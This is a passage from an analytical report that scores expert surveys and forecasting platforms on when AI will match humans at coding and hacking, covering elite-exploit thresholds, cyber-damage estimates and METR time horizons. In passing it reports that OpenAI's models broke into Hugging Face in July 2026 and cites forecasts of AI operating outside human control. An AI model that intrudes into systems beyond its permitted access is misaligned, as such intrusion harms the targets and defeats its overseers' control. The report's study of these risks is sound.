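The survey also covers narrower milestones, including programming tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment processing site from scratch without help. They gave the same odds that one could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) on its own.

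The researchers expected these milestones in about five years and HLMI in 24, so they thought AI would complete substantial software projects about two decades before it could do everything. That ordering is useful even if both dates turn out to be wrong, because it suggests that AI researchers saw programming as one of the earlier skills AI would learn.

A payment site is an attractive target for attackers, and it can take payments correctly while still containing a vulnerability that exposes customers' card details. An AI that can build such a site may therefore be unable to secure it. Whether AI has reached the milestone also depends on whether one working site is enough or agents must build them reliably.

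The 2028 deadline has not passed. Even when it does, one 50% forecast will be little evidence of how accurate the respondents were. A fair test would have to include every milestone with a 50% date of 2028 or earlier.

### Whose opinions the AI Impacts survey collects

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In their journal article on that round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could only check characteristics they could measure, so people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a related concern that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

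For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers who ran the survey think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Those staff are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, so having too few of them may make the forecast dates too late. An excess of optimists among the respondents would make the dates too early, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

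Few respondents are likely to be security specialists. An AI researcher may have a good sense of how quickly models improve but little idea of what it takes to turn a browser flaw into a working exploit.

The results were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. When the respondents answered, in December 2024, DARPA had not yet held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, and no model could complete AISI's expert-level security tasks. The survey is the most recently published in the series, but its forecast of 2042 should be compared with other forecasts from 2024.

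### GovAI's date for elite exploits

The GovAI survey is far smaller, but Halstead and Righetti asked directly about a security ability. They ran it as a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. They wanted to estimate how much damage AI could cause by helping people create worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves.

Their central concept is the threshold described earlier, which they call "Elite Exploit Uplift". It is reached when a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits for them in three months. An exploit is elite if it requires no action from the victim, lets an attacker run code on the machine remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, and works on more than 10 million systems.

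"Moderately skilled" individuals are those with broad competence in security who, without better AI, could carry out an operation lasting several weeks on up to $10,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate, based on their own small survey, that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such people worldwide. A quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, each able to do something that now mostly requires a state's resources.

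Other evidence suggests that the bar is very high. Halstead and Righetti estimate the market price of an elite exploit at about $10 million. In 2016 Google's Project Zero offered a first prize of $200,000 to anyone who could take over Android phones knowing only their numbers and email addresses, an attack that would have qualified as elite. The contest attracted no viable entries in six months. The two most damaging worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, both relied on leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed.

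Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. In this wave, respondents could revise their estimates after Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks.

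Before the first wave, the researchers tested and revised the questions twice with a small group. They also gave respondents a 16-page briefing, which left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. Respondents could not discuss their forecasts with each other.

The median dates given earlier, 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, come from the study's summary. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 as the first-wave medians. This one-year difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty from such a small sample. If the eight experts had been a random sample of all security experts, the true median would lie between their second-lowest and second-highest answers about 93% of the time.

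Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were available and easy to reach rather than a random sample, and some of them had commented on earlier drafts of the study. The two-year gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts is too small to show that either group understood the problem better.

### Why the dates now look too late

Halstead and Righetti think both medians "now appear conservative", meaning too late. At the time of the survey, AI was already good at finding flaws. XBOW, an AI system that searches for flaws, reached the top of the US rankings on the bug-bounty site HackerOne in June 2025 and the top of the global rankings by August. But models were poor at turning flaws into exploits, and Elite Exploit Uplift requires both skills.

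That weakness largely disappeared about three months after the second wave, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Besides its results on Firefox, Anthropic reported that the model had written exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Respondents who expected exploit writing to improve at its previous pace had no reason to expect this so soon.

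Halstead and Righetti nevertheless judge that AI has not reached the bar, partly because access to the model was restricted. Anthropic initially gave it to about 150 vetted organisations, and the public version, Fable, had strong cyber safeguards.

They also examined the exploits and found none that met all four conditions. The closest was an attack on FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers. It needed no action from the victim and gave the attacker complete remote control, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than 10 million systems. Anthropic's results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, while the definition concerns what a moderately skilled person can do alone. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

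This reasoning is sound, but it shows that the forecast is ambiguous about whether the date is when AI passes the bar or when someone shows that it has. The definition calls for a study of what hackers achieve with access to frontier models. Halstead and Righetti reached their judgement without such a study, based on who has access and what Anthropic has described. The study would be expensive, because it would need enough hackers working full-time for three months, and there would be obvious objections to running it, so AI could pass the bar well before anyone could show that it had.

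Access also complicates scoring these forecasts. In the risk questions, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to assume by default that companies release models with open weights and no safeguards. If respondents made the same assumption when they gave a date, they were forecasting technical ability alone. Halstead and Righetti's verdict on the bar in 2026 also takes account of Anthropic's decision to restrict its model. A respondent could have predicted technical progress exactly and still look years too early because the most capable companies held their models back. Anyone who scores these forecasts will have to decide whether "access" means the access hackers actually have or the access the survey asked respondents to imagine.

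### Estimates that nobody will be able to score

Most of the GovAI survey was about damage. The researchers divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimated two probabilities for the coming year: that attackers in the class could launch a data-destroying worm, and that at least one would be willing to if it could. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then:

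P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The product is the chance that no class attacks. Adding the five probabilities would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. If the five values of *p* are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, the formula gives about 14.2%, slightly less than their sum of 15%. If an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is about $1.4 billion a year.

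The researchers made this calculation for a baseline world in which AI stops improving and for one in which it has reached Elite Exploit Uplift. The difference in expected damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents also estimated the risk without the formula. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if AI had reached Elite Exploit Uplift, and their median estimate of total damage was two to five times as high.

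These forecasts are conditional, so people can score each one only if its condition holds. The baseline assumes that AI made no further progress after the survey, which is false. The other scenario assumes that a study at the end of 2025 found Elite Exploit Uplift, and no study did. Whether or not a $10 billion worm appears in 2026, we therefore won't learn whether the respondents were right about either scenario.

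The estimates can still guide decisions. The respondents and the researchers broadly agreed that writing an elite exploit is much harder than the other steps in making a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. This is a good reason to test AI models for that ability in particular, however much damage a worm would do.

The median expert and the median superforecaster also both thought that safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders an unrestricted model four months before its open release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and the backlog of unpatched flaws described earlier supports their doubt.

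The two waves are also hard to compare on these questions. Respondents in the first wave estimated attackers' capability and willingness over three months, and those in the second over twelve. A change in the answers could reflect new evidence, the longer period or the loss of half the experts.

### Who is expected to gain first

Experts also disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), by six researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and Stanford, divides attack and defence into steps and grades AI's effect on each. The grades range from no demonstrated effect, through demonstrations in research papers and early real-world use, to large-scale use.

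Guo and colleagues found that AI had influenced attack more than defence. Many attacks on people, such as phishing, already used AI on a large scale, while most AI attacks on software existed only in research. Defenders used AI to detect threats, but few organisations used it widely to sort and repair vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort to build safer systems could eventually give defenders the advantage.

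Parts of this assessment were soon out of date. In the tests that Guo and colleagues reviewed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models covered, performed at the level of a security practitioner but below that of an expert. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding in most of its attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks. Their point about repair has held up better. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found and reported still have no known patch, although Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that a well-staffed defender can fix hundreds at once.

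The forecast about the balance between attack and defence is hard to check because "short term" and "eventually" have no dates, and the balance has no agreed measure. If attackers still had the advantage in 2030, one person could say that the short term had not ended, and another that the forecast of a later shift had failed.

People who work in US national security gave a similar answer a year later in IST's survey, which ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. On cybersecurity, they were optimistic about AI-enabled defence but expected attackers to benefit first (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

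Among IST's respondents, 52% rated AI-assisted discovery and use of vulnerabilities as a critical risk, and 90% rated it critical or high. Only 35% rated AI-enhanced social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, as critical. By contrast, Guo and colleagues described a real world in 2025 where attacks on people were more advanced than attacks on software. The difference is consistent with what models achieved in between, but Guo and colleagues were reviewing past attacks, while IST's respondents were judging future risk.

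The same respondents saw cybersecurity as AI's greatest opportunity. When IST asked which government functions could benefit most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities. Asked to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies, respondents gave AI for software and cybersecurity 22 points on average. An equal split would have given it about 17.

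The respondents thought slow institutions were the main obstacle. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response, ahead of laws and regulations at 48%. They may well be right, but most of them work or have worked in government, and they know its delays better than they know the limits of AI models. Their answers are ratings and priorities, so later events may make them seem more or less sensible, but there is no way to score their accuracy.

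### Dates from national security practitioners

IST's survey did ask for dates for AI in general. It defined "AGI-like" systems (from artificial general intelligence) as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (from artificial superintelligence) as significantly surpassing people in all domains. For each date, respondents gave early, central and late estimates, corresponding to probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

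The median central estimate for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80% of respondents put theirs at 2035 or earlier. The median for the step from AGI-like to ASI-like systems was 2038. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the typical gap as five years, although the two medians are six years apart. Both figures can be correct, because the median of respondents' individual gaps can differ from the gap between the medians. Twenty respondents said the second step would never happen. If the 2038 median excludes them, including them would make it later.

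AGI-like systems would, by definition, match skilled people at every kind of security work. The typical national security practitioner in IST's 2026 survey expected such systems by 2032, which implies human-level ability to find, patch and prevent flaws by then at the latest. The median security expert in GovAI's 2025 survey gave almost the same year, 2031 or 2032, for a single hacking ability, Elite Exploit Uplift.

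The comparison has limits, because GovAI's threshold depends on whether a model helps ordinary hackers, as well as on what it can do. But Mythos Preview appeared between the two surveys, and some of the GovAI experts would probably give an earlier date if asked today.

IST's date is also ten years earlier than AI Impacts' date of 2042. Three differences could explain this. IST did its survey at least 16 months after AI Impacts, when opinions were changing quickly. Its definition does not require machines to be cheaper than people, and it surveyed a different kind of person.

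IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, accepted suggestions from participants, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the 111 respondents may overrepresent people who already think AI is an important policy issue. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, but only 16% named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also supported the survey, but there is no sign that this affected the answers.

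The survey closed days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the respondents' high ratings for AI-assisted hacking were not a reaction to that news.

### What more respondents would add

The table sets out the forecasts that come closest to software security.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Event | Central date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
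| AI Impacts, 2023 round (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI builds a payment site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Deadline not reached |
| AI Impacts, latest round (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Open |
| GovAI (Halstead and Righetti) | From July 2025 | 8 experts and 13 superforecasters in the first wave | Elite Exploit Uplift | 2031 or 2032 (experts); 2029 or 2030 (superforecasters) | Not met, in the researchers' view; dates look late |
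| IST (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 | Open |

Surveys with more respondents are not necessarily more accurate. Halstead and Righetti argue that combining many people's estimates improves accuracy because individual errors tend to cancel. But errors that everyone shares do not cancel, and respondents who read the same news and see the same models are likely to share many.

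A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of *n* forecasters is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half of σ². The typical error is then 0.73σ with 13 forecasters and 0.71σ with 1,580, so having more than a hundred times as many would reduce the error by about 4%.

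The GovAI respondents' shared error is understandable. In mid-2025 they could all see that AI was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them, and anyone who expected that weakness to last would have given a late date. A thousand more respondents with the same evidence would probably have done the same.

A median can also hide disagreement. IST asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but few respondents gave an answer near it. Answers clustered towards the two ends, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%. In a date forecast, a similar split could mean that half the experts expect an ability next year and half expect it in 2040. That would call for very different preparations than if most experts expected it around 2032.

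Halstead and Righetti recommend a larger survey and suggest letting respondents see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Seeing the reasoning would help more than adding respondents, because it would give them information they did not already share. Surveying a standing group, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, again after each major model release would also show how quickly its members correct a shared mistake.

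## Predictions by panels and forecasting platforms, checked against results

Most of the dates in the expert surveys are years away, so nobody can score them yet. Forecasting panels and websites also ask about events a few months or a year away, and several of their questions on coding, hacking and cyberattacks have now closed. The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025, and its results are now known. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly once a month. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative have posed single questions that anyone can answer.

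### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey with the AI Futures Project, a group known for scenarios of very fast AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Every question was optional.

The organisers recruited people through social media, a mailing list and their own contacts, and the group was young and unusually worried about AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four out of five of those had five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected machines to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in the same winter gave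 2042 for a similar milestone, so AI Digest's respondents expected it much sooner than the field as a whole.

One question was about the best AI score on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team had needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and about 25 hours for the hardest. The organisers told respondents that the best AI score so far was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%.

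Another question covered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix 500 real problems from Python projects. Few of these are security flaws, but fixing ordinary bugs uses many of the same skills as patching security flaws. This time the median forecast was too high, at 88% compared with a result of 80.9%.

Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would report a cybersecurity risk level of Medium or higher for one of its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI assigns these levels itself, from Low to Critical. The median forecast was 60%, and OpenAI rated its Deep Research agent Medium within a few months of the survey. A 60% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better).

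The survey's median forecast looks modestly skilful on this question, but not when combined with its forecasts on two similar questions about other risks. The median was 65% for a rise in model autonomy, which happened, and 30% for a rise to High in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which Epoch AI also lists as having happened. The average Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

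The verdict depends on the decision to count the question on biological and other weapons, which could have been excluded. OpenAI replaced the framework behind these ratings in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question unresolvable. Without that question, the average would be 0.14, which is respectable.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Epoch AI draws two explanations from the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote down. The first is that people relied on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the trend in its scores. The second is that many expected AI companies not to publicize good results, because a high score would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks and would invite scrutiny.

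The first explanation fits the SWE-bench Verified forecasts. Respondents pointed out that scores were already climbing steeply and that companies tuned their models for the benchmark, and their forecasts were slightly too high. On Cybench, they had a similar record of rising scores but gave more weight to the difficulty of the tasks. Epoch AI says it can't tell how respondents got from "this is hard" to a number like 62%, so the explanation describes their reasoning better than it explains the size of the error.

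I would expect the second explanation to show up elsewhere in the survey.

Respondents as a group probably didn't expect enough secrecy to explain a 20-point miss. If they had thought companies would hide their models' cyber skills, they should also have doubted that OpenAI would report a higher cyber risk level, but their median forecast for that was 60%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had a published framework for rating its models, while no company was obliged to run Cybench.

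A third likely cause, which Epoch AI does not discuss for Cybench, is that the organisers gave an out-of-date best score of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. However, respondents who reasoned only from the benchmark's difficulty would not have changed their answers, so half is closer to an upper limit than a best guess for how much of the error the old score explains.

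Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70% of 130 intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any of the survey's five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of 146 did. The average share across the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. But all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so the hundreds of intervals test the forecasts against only five outcomes.

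At least one accurate median was partly luck. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the overall median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of respondents answered afterwards. Those who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low and those who answered after it were about 10 points too high, so their errors happened to cancel.

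### What the rankings say about longer forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that staff members Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen placed 10th and 16th overall out of 413, and that the project's staff did particularly well on Cybench. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress, so the good results on Cybench may reflect a general expectation of fast progress rather than special insight into security. Lifland decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

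Lifland also suggests that a naive reading of the benchmark forecasts' accuracy puts AI roughly on track to reach human level in 2030, the respondents' median date. But when Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, the second group forecast the benchmarks slightly better, and the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). If both groups forecast benchmarks equally well, we can't use their accuracy on benchmarks to judge whose date is right.

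The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. That survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its year-end questions can't be fully scored until the year is over.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is closer to the standing group that would help correct shared mistakes. It includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most of the superforecasters qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament, and the others through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Research has found that superforecasters stay accurate for years, but that research was on geopolitics.

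The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that came from a 2022 tournament and had resolved by mid-2025, so it is not obvious whose answers deserve more weight. The institute has also found that both groups underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

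The panel also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

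The problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and a later set could be harder than the one for the third quarter of 2025, on which GPT-5.2 was scored. The institute nevertheless says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more, so the expert forecast will be at least 19 points too low.

The set is also small. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI models had already solved. Treating the 15 problems as a sample of similar ones gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 58% for GPT-5.2's true success rate. The forecast was wrong under the question's rules, but the score is weak evidence that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

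LEAP respondents disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, almost double the median expert's forecast. The institute plans to identify who was most accurate on such questions and examine their other predictions, which should eventually be more useful than the median.

### Forecasts of longer tasks

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software tasks. The baseline that day was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

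METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the model's time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts' figure, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

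The expert median implied that the figure would double about every seven months from the survey's opening. It roughly doubled in less than three weeks, but that overstates the pace of progress because Mythos Preview already existed when the survey opened and METR had not yet added it. As with Cybench, forecasters started from a published figure that did not yet reflect the best model.

The panel also estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

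The two expert medians imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings. Even if the experts meant the start of 2030, growth after the end of 2026 would take about two and a half years per doubling, compared with seven months before then. Some experts may have had reasons to expect this. Others may have anchored the short forecast on the current figure and the long one on a general sense of "around 2030". Forecasters can avoid this inconsistency by working out the growth rate each answer requires before submitting it.

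These horizons cover software tasks in general and provide little information about security. An AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability could perhaps patch a complicated flaw, but it might still be far from able to produce the elite exploits for which the median forecast of GovAI's experts was 2031 or 2032.

### When a forecast date does not mean what it seems to

In February 2026 the institute published the panel's fifth survey wave. It included a question on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to surpass that accuracy by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

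Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this made the forecasters sound more impressed by AI than they were. Many thought AI would pass early because of the benchmark's design. It contains many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement, and researchers test many AI systems every two weeks, so one might pass by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this reading, but it quotes respondents who raised those objections.

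The same gap can appear in security forecasts. A respondent might expect AI to solve nearly every Cybench task in 2026 and still doubt that it could break into a well-defended company. Readers can tell whether respondents expect a real change or just a high score only by reading their reasons along with the median.

### Questions about attacks

Forecasters have also predicted harm from AI-enabled attacks. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community forecast, based on 84 people's predictions, was 1%, and the question resolved No.

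A later question had a much lower bar for damage. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption...* (2025) asked whether this would happen in any of the 19 countries in the G20 before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. Between 19 December 2025 and the deadline, 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and RAND ruled that no such attack had happened.

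The demanding conditions concerned evidence. A government, major security firm or similar body had to link the attack to a state, and credible reports had to describe a substantial use of AI. The attack also had to cause disruption, so spying alone did not count. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of an espionage campaign. A repeat of that campaign would have met the condition on AI but not the one on disruption.

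"Did not happen" therefore means that nobody had credibly reported a qualifying attack by the deadline. Evidence about AI's role can appear after a question has closed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes later reports that hackers from Iran and China were using AI to scale up their attacks, with critical infrastructure in the US and UK among the targets. These reports don't show that RAND's ruling was wrong, since a target may suffer no outage.

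The 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016 and the 1% forecast has a score of 0.0001. Both are nearly perfect, but a score on a single question is little evidence of skill. RAND's figure is also the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack. The crowd's December forecast would be a fairer test.

Metaculus also hosted a copy of AI Digest's question about OpenAI's cyber risk level, under the title *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st...*. It resolved Yes, but only eight people took part, too few for a useful crowd forecast.

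### Longer forecasts of damage

LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on money lost to cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

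| Year | Losses if AI progress is slow | Losses if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise cybercrime losses in 2031 by about half, to $70 billion. Losses would then grow by about 22% a year from 2025, more slowly than the roughly 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, even with AI as good as the best human hackers. That may be right if defences improve too, but the forecast is surprisingly low. Experts put a one-in-four chance on losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid case, which would mean growth of about 28% a year.

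Losses are also a poor measure of how secure software is. Many respondents expected deception to drive these losses, through faked voices, faked videos and personalised messages, and even perfect patching would not stop people from being tricked into sending money. The forecasts will also be hard to score, because even the 2026 figures depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes. If such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the expert medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by then, from all causes.

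The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Errors on capability and on real-world events

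The table below compares the main forecasts with results. For yes-or-no questions, the error is the Brier score.

| What people forecast | Who, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
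| OpenAI reports Medium cyber risk by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | About three times too high |
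| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | LEAP experts, November to December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Still open |
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025 | Metaculus users, from May 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| State AI-enabled attack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND forecasters, final forecast | 4% | No | 0.0016 |

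The capability forecasts for hacking and hard programming were both far too low, while the forecast for ordinary bug fixing was somewhat too high. This is a small sample, but it suggests that people who predict progress in security from progress in everyday coding may still underestimate how quickly hacking scores rise.

AI Digest's respondents did worse on the two broader questions about society than on benchmarks. Their 80% intervals contained the result 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern, compared with 81% for benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. Revenue grew faster than expected and public concern more slowly, so these results don't support a general claim that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects.

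Forecasts about attacks have the best scores in the table, but only because the questions concern rare disasters that did not occur. The questions also exclude many important events. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would not have counted under either question, even with a later deadline, because no state was behind it and nobody blamed it for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster. Questions about more common events, such as how many known flaws attackers exploit within a week of disclosure, would produce enough outcomes to show who can forecast the effects of AI on security.

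## Projections from the length of tasks AI can complete

Researchers can also forecast by measuring how quickly AI has improved and extending the trend, rather than asking people for dates. For software and security, they often use time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. METR introduced this measure for software tasks in March 2025. Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied it to hacking a few months later, and Lyptus Research, which he later formed, repeated the work with better data. AISI keeps its own series. All of these trends showed fast progress, but the models of spring 2026 far exceeded AISI's trends.

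### How METR measures a horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or security, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable timings.

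METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the people timed on each task start with little background. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so the horizon probably overstates how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, using software that lets the model operate tools, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and one way to write it is:

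P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^a)

Here L is the time a person needs, H₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H₅₀, the chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/a)

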